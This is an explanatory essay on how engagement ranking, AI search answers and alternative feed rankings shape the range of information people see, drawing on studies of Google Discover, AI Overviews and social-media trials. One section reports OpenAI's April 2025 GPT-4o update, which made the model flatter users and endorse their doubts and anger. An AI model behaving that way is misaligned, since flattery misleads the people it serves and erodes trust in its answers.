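Google told Press Gazette that it kept the vast majority of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover. It promised a "fix" for this type of spam in November 2025, but a year later it was still removing sites by hand. Le Fil IA's *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the French outlet Next, reports that Google removed nine French sites in early November 2026. The sites had supplied about 2% of the articles Discover served in France. Some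 belonged to established publishers. Three were magazine sites owned by Reworld Media, and a subcontractor ran four others under the names of the newspapers *Ouest-France* and *20 Minutes*.

*Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* (Southern, 2026) reported on December 4, 2026 that Discover now uses the signals Google Search uses against mass-produced AI text. An eligibility check also filters out low-quality material and articles that break Google's rules. Like YouTube, which scores authority, Google is adding judgements of quality because clicks alone let in too much bad material. Google does not object to machine-written content as such, and *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (Southern, 2026) describes job listings for teams that will generate content for the feed.

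### From what people click to what gets written

These sites show how ranking can change the supply of information. Clementson describes engagement ranking as a selection environment in which some messages get more attention, the people who post learn which ones spread, and the material available to everyone gradually changes. Polish parties and BuzzFeed gave similar accounts of Facebook's 2018 formula. The political scientist Kevin Munger considers this feedback from audiences to producers by far the largest effect of social media, and thinks that researchers who experiment on individual users are looking for effects in the wrong place.

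Supply can change in two ways. Existing producers may alter their work, as an Upworthy editor does after seeing the results of a headline test, or new producers may enter because the ranking makes a certain kind of article profitable, as with the French sites. Filters can deal with some of the newcomers, but it is harder to find a rule that would stop a respectable newspaper from covering fewer council meetings.

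Publishers also appear to be changing what they cover. According to Press Gazette, many are writing more original news and analysis and fewer "evergreen" articles, which stay useful for a long time and used to draw readers from search. Newcomers to a subject need evergreen articles, such as an explanation of how a pension system works. But the main cause of the change appears to be the loss of search traffic, not a preference for sensational stories, and original reporting adds information that yet another explanation of pensions would not.

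### A model of clickbait and quality

A publisher can attract readers with better work or with cheap tricks, and engagement rewards both. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, worked out what publishers would do in that position. In a simple version of their model, two publishers each write one article, and all readers are alike:

engagement = quality + clickbait

value to the reader = 1 + quality − clickbait

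cost to the publisher = quality + γ × clickbait

Here γ (at least 0 and less than 1) is the cost of clickbait relative to quality. The platform shows the more engaging of the two articles, leaving out any whose value to the reader is below zero. The publisher of the article shown earns 1.

Suppose adding clickbait takes no effort (γ = 0). Each publisher then adds clickbait until the article is only just worth opening. After that, a publisher can gain more engagement only by improving the article, because readers tolerate more clickbait in a better article. The articles with the most clickbait are therefore also the best ones. Neither publisher can settle on a fixed level of quality, since the other would choose a slightly higher level and win. In equilibrium, each picks a level at random between 0 and 1, and the winning article's quality averages two-thirds.

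| Ranking rule | Average quality | Average clickbait | Average value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, free clickbait | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Engagement, clickbait at half the cost of quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Quality only | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Engagement ranking raises quality in this model. When clickbait takes publishers no effort, readers get articles as good as they would under ranking by quality alone, whereas random choice gives publishers no reason to make any effort. However, the clickbait cancels everything readers would have gained, leaving them worse off than under random choice.

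Making clickbait more expensive lowers the quality of articles, because publishers still need clickbait to compete and have less left to spend on the rest. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms should publish their formulas, so that publishers waste less effort working out how to exploit them. Their conclusion would support X's decision to release its weights, but the worry that disclosure helps spammers goes back at least to Granka's defence of search engines.

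These conclusions depend on two assumptions that fit news poorly. The first is that readers know what an article is worth to them before they open it, so they never open one that is worth less than nothing. The free television licence story succeeded because readers could not tell what it was worth in advance. The second, which comes from the 1 in the formula for value, is that an article written with no effort is still worth reading. If such an article is worth nothing, readers get zero value from both random choice and engagement ranking, and the case against engagement ranking is weaker.

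Readers also differ in how much clickbait they tolerate. With two groups of readers, engagement ranking can serve them better or worse than random choice, depending on the mixture. If there are many groups with very different tolerances, each publisher aims at one of them and has little reason to spend much on quality. With N groups and clickbait that costs nothing to produce, average quality can fall to 1/N or less, compared with two-thirds under quality ranking. A platform can then get less engagement by ranking for engagement than by ranking for quality. Even a purely commercial company therefore has a reason to change, but doing so is difficult because it can observe clicks but not quality.

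Immorlica and colleagues tested the predicted link between quality and clickbait on tweets that Milli and colleagues collected, using anger as the measure of clickbait and the number of likes as the measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are a doubtful measure of quality here, since an angry tweet may attract likes because it is angry.

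### When publishers compete for a varied results page

That model gives each reader one article, so it cannot show whether a list leaves anything out. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) studies publishers who compete for places on a whole page of search results. It starts from the earlier finding that publishers tend to copy pages that already rank high. It also builds on the finding that the probability ranking principle, which works well for a fixed collection of documents, reduces the range of topics once publishers can rewrite their pages in response.

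In the five-slot example, if view A fills every slot, a site that writes about view C gets no visitors from that query and can gain some only by writing about A. In time there may be no good page about C left for any system to show. If the ranking rewards variety, whoever wrote the sixth-best page on A would do better to write about B. Earlier work found that diversified results reduce copying.

When a page's rank depends on what the other pages cover, each rewrite changes what everyone else should write. Reinman and colleagues show that with two common diversification methods, there is sometimes no stable outcome, so publishers could keep changing their pages indefinitely. The researchers propose ranking functions that guarantee stability, but find a trade-off between stability and variety. They assume that every publisher knows the ranking function and competes for a single query. Real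 publishers know less and write for many queries at once, which might slow the changes down.

### What variety costs in clicks

A newsroom that wants its recommender to offer a wider range needs a measure that software can apply. The concentration index from the German experiment is one option, though it describes what people read and not what the page offered them. The xQuAD method, one of the two that Reinman and colleagues analyse, works on the page itself. It fills the slots one at a time and scores each remaining article as

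λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × relevance to parts of the subject not yet covered

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the newsroom chooses. Suppose the five-slot example describes a front page about a pension reform, with 60%, 30% and 10% of readers again holding views A, B and C and clicking only articles for their own view. Each article covers one view completely, and its relevance is the share of readers who hold that view.

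| λ | List | Views shown | Average clicks per reader | Readers who click at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A A A A A | 1 of 3 | 1.50 | 58% |
| 0.4 | A B A A A | 2 of 3 | 1.35 | 71% |
| 0.1 | A B C A A | 3 of 3 | 1.10 | 72.5% |

View C appears only if λ is below one-sixth, so a newsroom could adopt a diversity method, choose a moderate setting and still leave out the smallest view. Including all three views reduces total clicks by 27%, but more readers find something to open. Real readers sometimes click articles they disagree with, which would make the loss smaller.

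The German experiment gives a rough idea of what a site loses by not personalising. The fourth slot received about 3% of the site's clicks, and the algorithm raised clicks on that slot by about 4%, or roughly 0.1% of the site's total. Claussen and colleagues estimate that if every slot gained as much, the site would add 4.5 million clicks a month to its existing 120 million. Those clicks would bring in about $18,000 in advertising, before the cost of running the system.

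That is a modest sum for a large publisher to give up, and a public broadcaster with a duty to offer varied coverage has even less reason to pursue it. But the loss would be greater with frequent readers, for whom the algorithm did much better than the editor. The figure also doesn't measure the cost of variety itself, because the editor did not design the page to be as varied as possible.

A site can also limit how much of the page it personalises. In the experiment, every reader saw the editor's top three stories, so even someone whose fourth story was always about football saw the day's main news above it. The algorithm could choose only from articles that editors had already placed on the page.

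## AI answers: one response in place of a list of results

Readers of a front page or a results page choose among several items. Search companies now often put a single written answer above the list of results or in place of it. Google's AI Overviews are summaries at the top of an ordinary results page, while its AI Mode is a separate, conversational form of search. ChatGPT shows an answer with links to sources inside it or in a side panel. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a company figure that more than 2 billion people were seeing AI Overviews by July 2025.

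A written answer could be more complete than a list, since it can combine a dozen pages in a few paragraphs. It could also leave out a view and give readers no sign that the view exists.

### From question to answer

An AI search system typically rewrites the question, retrieves pages, selects passages from them, writes the answer and cites sources. A view can drop out at any of these steps.

ChatGPT often turns a question into several shorter queries, sends them to other search providers, and then sends more specific queries based on the first results. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search* says it may also use stored information about the user. If it has stored that someone is vegan and lives in San Francisco, it may turn a question about nearby restaurants into "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". The same mechanism could narrow a political question to fit the user's known opinions, though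 OpenAI gives no example of this.

Rewriting can also broaden a search. Google calls its method "query fan-out" and gives the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds. The model might search for herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. A user who had thought only of herbicides would get the alternatives too, much as people did in Leung and Urminsky's experiments with broader queries.

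Google says that its AI features retrieve pages through its core ranking systems. The antitrust trial established that those systems learn partly from clicks, so clicks probably affect which pages the AI model reads. This is an inference from two sources, and Google does not say in its guide that it ranks pages for AI answers by predicted clicks. OpenAI says only that its ranking depends on "a number of factors".

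Some pages are missing from AI answers because their owners have withdrawn them. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini chatbot never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, when answering thousands of queries. All 21 use a crawler setting to block Gemini from using their pages. Google is also testing a control that lets sites opt out of AI answers while remaining in ordinary results.

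The model must then fit what it retrieved into a few paragraphs. A page may explain both sides of a dispute while the selected passage covers only one. The summary can also leave out views in that passage. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, cites earlier research in which language models' summaries under-represented some of the perspectives in their sources. The reference summaries used for comparison did the same.

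Citations should let readers check an AI answer. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages. They found no support for 11% of the claims. In most of these cases no cited page mentioned the claim, but 2.7% of all claims contradicted a cited page. The true unsupported rate may be as low as 5%, because the researchers could not read cited videos and social media posts. The test covers only the claims an Overview makes, so an Overview could pass and still omit half the subject.

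Small losses at each step can add up. If a minority view had an independent 90% chance of being kept at each of the five steps, it would appear in about 59% of answers. These numbers are invented, and none of the studies described here reports such figures for a real product.

### One verdict or ten results that disagree

A reader who opens only the first link on a results page can still see nine others, and their titles may show that they disagree. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) labelled Google's first ten results for questions that allow a yes, a no or a mixed answer, such as whether K-pop songs now rarely have fully Korean titles. All ten results had the same label for only 16% of the questions. Of the answers from five AI systems, 55% were yes, 19% no and 26% mixed.

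About three-quarters of the AI answers took one side, whereas ten web pages seldom all took the same side. That isn't always a fault, because some of the questions have a correct answer. A single muddled page among the ten also counts as disagreement. A reader asking whether two Spanish provinces share a border is better off with a plain yes or no, provided it is right.

However, the verdicts were unstable. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated a question after five minutes, with randomness set as low as each system allowed, the label changed in 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the system. For example, the AI Overview answer to whether the province of Soria borders Navarre changed from no to yes. Two people who ask the same contested question may therefore get opposite answers without knowing it. The totals could still look balanced, as with the personalised page in the five-slot example.

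The loss is smaller for AI Overviews than for chatbots, because the ordinary results still appear below them. How much smaller depends on how often people scroll down to those results.

### Which sources AI answers use

AI Overviews usually cite several sources, with a median of eight in Xu and colleagues' sample. Grossman and colleagues counted an average of 9.2, compared with 8.8 ordinary results. The number varies more in other products. In tests by Kirsten and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o that always searched cited a median of four pages, while a version for which searching was optional usually cited none.

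Four large studies compared the sites AI answers draw on with those in Google's ordinary results. The fourth is *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026).

| Study | Queries | Collected | Sites used in AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirsten and colleagues | 4,706 | Summer and September 2025 | Less popular; 53% of AI Overview sites absent from the top ten results |
| Grossman and colleagues | 11,500 | December 2025 | Less popular; AI Overviews and ordinary results shared 18% of their combined sources |
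| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 | March–April 2026 | Less concentrated; 30% absent from the first page |
| Aral and colleagues | 12,000, run twice | 2024 and 2025 | More often among the 1,000 most visited sites |

The first three studies suggest that AI answers draw on a wider range of websites than the results page does. In Xu and colleagues' data, the five most cited sites received 20% of the citations in AI Overviews, while the five most common sites on the first page received 47% of its links. Much of that gap probably comes from social platforms, which supplied half of the first-page links but only 14% of the citations. The researchers counted every link on the first page, about 32 per query, so the comparison covers far more than the traditional ten results.

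Aral and colleagues found the opposite, and also found that AI search used more sources with low credibility ratings. Xu and colleagues found that the sites in AI Overviews were more credible on average than those on the whole first page, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the top ordinary result, which people are most likely to open, scored slightly higher than the Overview, at 0.78 to 0.74. The two studies used different queries, countries and credibility ratings, and Google may have changed the system between them, so the conflict is unresolved.

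*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that AI Overviews for medical questions cited 44% of the pages in Google's top five results. The overviews drew more on commercial health publishers than ordinary search did, and less on academic health systems and government services.

Companies differ widely in how they spread their citations. The 25 most cited sites received 16% of Microsoft Copilot's citations, 28% of Gemini's, 30% of ChatGPT's and 32% of Perplexity's, according to *Synthetic Sources?* (2026). In AI summaries for Chinese queries, one site supplied 27% of all source references on Baidu, China's best-known search engine, while the leading site on Google supplied 7%, according to *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026). Differences this large suggest that concentration depends more on how a company builds its product than on the answer format.

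Low overlap between AI Overviews and ordinary results isn't a loss in itself, because someone who reads both will see more sources than either provides alone. Google's ordinary results overlap even less with Bing's than with Google's own AI Overviews, by a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list.

### How many topics an answer covers

The most direct test of comprehensiveness counts topics instead of sites. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to list the topics that came up for each query, then measured the share that each system mentioned. Google's ordinary results covered 78% on average, and the AI systems covered between 71% and 78%. The AI systems had often consulted different and more obscure pages, but they did not cover more topics.

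The queries on which the systems agreed least were often vague, such as "what is an example of inequality?" For these queries, ordinary search results covered 67% of the concepts, AI Overviews covered 55%, and the version of GPT-4o that rarely searched covered 48%. A list of results can cover several interpretations of a vague question, while a single answer tends to settle on one.

These figures favor the AI systems in one way, because the researchers compared complete answers with only the titles and short extracts on the results page. When they included the full text of the pages, they found more concepts, but also material less relevant to the query. But many people never open those pages, so for them the extracts may be the fairer comparison.

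Aral and colleagues instead measured how much distinct information the texts contained, and found less variety in AI results in every category of query. The difference remained after they used software to paraphrase both kinds of text into the same style. Both findings can be true if an AI answer mentions the usual topics but gives much the same information about each as other answers do.

### Questions on which people disagree

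Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says that the company designed AI Mode to be neutral and to avoid responses "that could be interpreted as taking a position on a disputed topic". It acknowledges that if most of the web favours one view, answers may reflect that imbalance. It also warns of the opposite error, treating two things as equivalent when they are not. Google's approach does not set a standard of balance, so much of the result depends on which web pages are available.

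Companies can also deal with disputes by giving no AI answer. Google showed AI Overviews for only 7.5% of trending political queries in Xu and colleagues' sample, compared with 26.6% for health. But when Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for, Google showed an Overview 94% of the time.

Grossman and colleagues also entered 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat to reduce global warming. The resulting AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no 33.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% for Gemini's answers. Some of these Overviews may have given the other side further down, and Google wrote its neutrality rule for AI Mode. But a reader who stops after the first sentence gets only a yes or a no on a political question. Gemini is also a Google product, so its lower rate suggests that such openings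 are avoidable.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) applied a stricter test to whole answers. In August 2025 the researchers put 168 questions from a debate website to several AI search products. They used a language model to label the statements in each answer as for or against, and called an answer one-sided unless it contained both kinds. "Deep research" products spend longer searching and produce a report.

| Product | One-sided answers |
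|---|---|
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% |
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% |

These rates are high, given that one opposing sentence was enough to make an answer count as two-sided. However, the wording of the questions may explain many of the one-sided answers. The paper's example, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", calls for one side. GPT-5's deep research product gave one-sided answers to both the positive and the negative form of the same debate, so a user asking either form would have got support for the assumption in the question.

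This is another example of the narrow search effect. Google acknowledges that AI Mode may answer "Why is an iguana a good pet?" differently from "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?", and defends this as responding to what the person wants. But an AI system already rewrites the query, so it could easily add the opposite question. All of these products have newer versions, so the percentages may have changed.

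### Fewer visits to the sources

Readers can find what an AI answer leaves out by opening its sources. The best evidence on whether they do so comes from a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a Chrome extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. A control group used Google as usual, and a third group had to use AI Mode.

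Google produced an Overview for 42% of the searches. On those searches, people who saw it clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary results, 38% fewer than the 0.61 clicked by people whose Overview the extension had hidden. Searches that ended without any click were 33% more common among those who saw the Overview. A later summary by Agarwal (2026) puts the decrease at 39.8% and the increase at 34.5%. For queries that produced no Overview, the two groups clicked equally often, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference. Across all searches, Overviews removed about one click for every ten searches.

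Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how often the two groups searched or in how they rated the experience, so there was no sign that Overviews had spared people a nuisance by reducing those clicks. Google's 2025 document says that people who use AI Overviews search more, are more satisfied, and visit a greater diversity of sites. The experiment's ratings came from a survey after only two weeks, so they can't rule out small benefits. The experiment also covered only desktop browsing, while many people search on phones.

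Clicks seemed to fall much further in AI Mode, but many people in that group dropped out or bypassed the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusually fond of AI. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat the result as exploratory.

Observational studies also link AI summaries to fewer clicks through to websites. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one, as Aral and colleagues report. *User First Intelligence* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that people rarely click the links in the summary itself. Another study, cited by Xu and colleagues, estimated that AI Overviews cut traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%.

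At least half of the pages that AI Overviews cited in Xu and colleagues' study carried display advertising, which earns money only when someone opens the page. If lost visits lead these publishers to write less or block AI systems, later answers will have less to draw on. This is plausible, but none of these studies followed publishers for long enough to test it. Google's own advertising revenue is less exposed, since Agarwal and Sen found that Overviews did not reduce clicks on its sponsored links.

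In May 2026 Google changed its AI features to show more links. According to PPC Land (2026), it added a section called "explore new angles" to the end of many responses. Like a results page, this section shows readers that there is more to the subject. Agarwal and Sen's data predate the change.

### Approval in place of the click

An AI answer has no list to rank, so a company needs another way to decide what a good response is. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's method. After a model has learned from examples of good responses, OpenAI trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and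 whether users like it. Staff choose how much each signal counts, as X's staff do for likes and replies.

Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. On the main signal, a candid answer scores 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. On user approval, the candid answer scores 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If approval has a weight of 0.5, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 1.00 to 0.95. If the weight is 1, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.4 to 1.2. Changing this one weight can therefore favor flattery even if nobody at the company wants it. These scores are invented, and OpenAI has not published its real ones.

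Approval has one clear advantage over a click, because people click before reading and approve after. A feed uses predicted clicks to choose among existing posts for one person. But approval used as a reward signal changes the model that writes everyone's answers, so the tastes of people who press the thumbs-up button can affect people who never press it.

Google says it tested AI Overviews before launch with the same paid raters and side-by-side comparisons that it uses for ordinary search. In its document on AI Mode, it says that training rewards statements that are likely to be accurate and are supported by the retrieved material. Google also invites user feedback there, but does not say that it uses users' approval as a reward signal.

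### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25, 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the evening of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

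The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. According to the company's early assessment, the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

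Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly concerned with tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the model.

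The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. A model trained partly to win approval will probably do well in a test that measures approval, even if it has other faults.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behaviour problems could now block a launch even when user trials looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. It also said it would refine its training and the model's standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy.

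This is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders can't check how much the new signal contributed. It does document that OpenAI used approval to train a chatbot and believes this made the model too agreeable. OpenAI described flattery and emotional validation but did not measure whether the updated model left out opposing views on public questions, so the link to one-sided information is an inference. A model rewarded for agreeing seems likely to accept the assumption in a slanted question too, but *DeepTRACE* tested later products and did not trace their one-sidedness to any reward signal.

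"Usage patterns" in the user trial could include how often people come back, though OpenAI does not define the term. Counting visits in a test is different from training a model to increase them, and OpenAI's account does not describe such training.

A sycophancy test can detect a model that agrees too readily, but it may not detect one whose polite and accurate answers leave something out. Thumbs-up ratings miss these omissions for the same reason clicks do.

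## Field trials of feeds ranked for other goals

Clicks, watch time and thumbs-up ratings record how people react to what a system has shown them. A ranking system can also score posts by their content, for example by whether they contain insults or come from a reliable news outlet. Academics have tried such rankings using browser extensions that change volunteers' feeds before the posts appear on the screen. These trials have mainly tested whether a different feed makes people less hostile to their political opponents. There is less evidence on whether it shows them more sides of a subject or teaches them more about it.

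### Five rankings on three platforms

The largest trial began as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a contest run from the University of California, Berkeley, that received 21 entries. The organisers tested three of them, along with two rankings of their own that used software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the work. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. The organisers randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking.

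When someone opened a feed, the extension sent up to 50 posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder them, remove some or add others. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them unchanged, so both groups had the same delay.

Four of the rankings were designed to reduce polarization, mostly through some form of bridging, which means favouring content that people on opposing sides both approve of, or that has traits thought to ease conflict. The simplest, Uprank Bridging, reordered posts and comments by their average score for six traits: reasoning, personal stories, compassion, respect, curiosity and a sense of shared interests. A second version also subtracted points for manipulative traits, such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and for toxic ones, such as insults and threats:

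score = bridging − ½ × manipulation − ½ × toxicity

Suppose a calm post scores 0.5 for bridging and 0.1 for each bad trait, while an angry but well-argued post scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for manipulation and 0.3 for toxicity. The first version ranks the angry post higher, 0.6 to 0.5. The second version, called Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, ranks the calm post higher, 0.4 to 0.2.

Diverse Approval used predicted agreement instead of traits. It replaced posts about political and social issues with others that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value. The model rated each post from 1 to 5 for an average Republican and for an average Democrat, and the lower rating became the bridging score. A post needed a bridging score of at least 3 to qualify, so a post rated 5 for one side and 2 for the other was excluded, even though its average was higher than that of a post rated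 3 for both.

Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of a feed with posts that went against expectations, such as the news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. Add News kept everything in the feed and inserted posts from 95 news organisations.

### Small changes in feeling

Stray and colleagues measured affective polarization with an index that combines warmth towards each party with how comfortable people are having friends in it. The table gives differences from the control group. The first three columns are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

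| Ranking | Polarization | Reported experience | News knowledge | Minutes a day on the three sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.041 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.028 | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.019 | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.019 | −0.30* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.089 | −0.03 |
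| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.024 | −0.19 |

The researchers had decided in advance to combine the five groups. Together, the rankings reduced the gap in warmth between people's own party and the other by 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. American polarization has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so this would reverse two and a half years of growth. However, the 1.5-point reduction is significant only at the 10% level, and about half of the drop in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own side.

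The result could also be due to chance, because the trial had ten primary outcomes. If the 5% threshold is divided by ten to account for this, the fall in polarization is no longer statistically significant, but the worsening of people's experience still is. All five estimates point the same way, and general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, which is some evidence that the effect is real. The trial can't show which ranking worked best. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisers expected to be able to detect effects of 0.1 standard deviations in a single group, more than twice the largest effect they found.

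One-off measures against polarization, such as a conversation or a quiz, reduce it by 5.4 points on average. Stray and colleagues argue that a change in ranking is still worthwhile because it can reach everyone on a platform and continue indefinitely, whereas the effects of a single conversation fade.

### Putting news back into the feed

Of these rankings, Add News came closest to restoring missing information. The researchers chose outlets that both NewsGuard and Ad Fontes rated reliable. They drew a quarter of the added posts from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. These posts could make up no more than 15% of what a person saw in a day.

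That could be a large change for a user of X. If a "For you" feed like those in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues received the maximum number of additions, news organisations' share of posts would rise from 11% to about 25%, nearly the level in the chronological feed.

Yet people in this group did not do better on a test of news knowledge. The estimate was slightly negative, with a margin of error from −0.22 to +0.04 standard deviations, so any gain was probably small. The test was narrow. In each survey, participants judged which of five recent political headlines were true. The researchers had altered some of them, including one that said a federal court had ruled that Google was not an illegal monopoly. People can learn about top stories like these almost anywhere, and the test would not have detected a better understanding of, for example, a pension reform.

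A technical failure may also have weakened the first comparison. Add News started on Facebook only on October 21, and the software that collected news posts there stopped working around the week of October 29, during the pre-election survey.

Across all five rankings, news knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations among people who did not identify with or lean towards the Democrats, while Democrats showed no clear change. The headlines differed from survey to survey, which may explain part of this difference.

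Add News could supply better sources on subjects already in a person's feed, but the way it personalised its choices made it poorly suited to adding missing subjects. The software took 50 posts that the platform had recently served to a person and found the five news posts most similar to each. The news posts that matched most often went into the feed. Someone whose feed was full of immigration and football would therefore get more news about both, while a subject absent from the feed had little chance of entering it. The researchers balanced the outlets before this step but did not check the balance of what each person received.

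Add News reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations. In an earlier Facebook experiment by Levy, people who followed news outlets from the other side also became slightly less polarized. But participants in the Add News group reported worse experiences than the control group, on an index of whether they had learned something useful and made meaningful connections, and whether they had seen things that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Stray and colleagues do not know the cause, but suggest that news can be upsetting and that a feed with more posts from strangers may have less of what people value.

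### What happened to engagement

The effects on time spent were mixed, although the paper's subtitle describes less polarization "without sacrificing engagement". People used these sites on their computers for only a few minutes a day. They spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (about 7% less) and 0.20 fewer on Reddit (about 11% less), but 0.32 more on X (about 11% more). Time on all three sites together fell by about 2%, a change significant only at the 10% level.

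The gain on X does not help Meta, which would lose 7% of the time that people like the trial's participants spend on Facebook. The gain came from people who already used X. Among participants who had used X for five minutes a week or less before the trial, time on X did not rise, and total time on the three sites fell by about twice as much as in the whole sample.

The headline figures may not describe all five rankings, either. They match the figures for the two rankings that only reordered posts to within a thousandth of a minute. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives −0.29 for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X, so the rise on X is less than half the published one. The method of comparison may explain this, because it matches people on the same date who are the same number of days into the trial. Three of the rankings started about a month late, but the researchers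 gave the control group the earlier start date, which may have left those three without anyone to match. The survey results come from a different method that does not have this problem.

The separate results give the subtitle better support. The two rankings that clearly reduced polarization had almost no effect on total time, although the margins of error would allow a loss of about 4%. Diverse Approval had the smallest effect on polarization and cut time on X by a sixth. So the trial showed no sign that a platform must give up more engagement to get a larger reduction in hostility. Stray concludes in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that existing feeds are not necessarily the best for business. He admits that the team cannot explain why X differed from the other two platforms.

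### Who took part, and how much of their feed changed

More than 255,000 people started the screening survey, and 17,095 installed the extension. The final sample of 9,386 includes only those who kept it for at least a week. Of these, 53% completed at least one later survey, and 3,739 answered the last one. People in the treated groups were no more likely to drop out than those in the control group, so attrition probably did not create the differences between them. But those who remained were unusually willing to let researchers alter their feeds for months, and about 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

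The extension also affected only a small part of what most participants saw. Just over half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, while the extension recorded an average of about eight and a half minutes on the three sites. It did not change the feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because less polarized people share less polarizing material and politicians and journalists would adapt to the new incentives. This is plausible, given that political parties told Facebook they had turned negative after 2018, but people who post for attention could also learn to imitate whatever traits the software ranks highly.

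### Moving hostile posts on X

An earlier trial changed one kind of content, which makes cause and effect clearer. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts up or down in the "For you" feeds of 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. The figures here come from an earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). The trial lasted ten days, with the feeds unchanged for the first three.

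A language model checked each political post for eight features, including dislike of the other party, opposition to working with it and support for political violence. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile. They made up about a tenth of people's feeds before the changes began. For one group, the extension pushed these posts down and cut the number people saw by 91%. For another group, it added an average of 11 a day, taken from the feeds of other participants with the same politics.

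At the end of the trial, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler. Supporters of both parties reacted in much the same way. While reading, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger, and those who saw more reported about 5 points more, but emotions did not differ significantly in the final survey. Three-quarters of the participants had not noticed any change in their experience.

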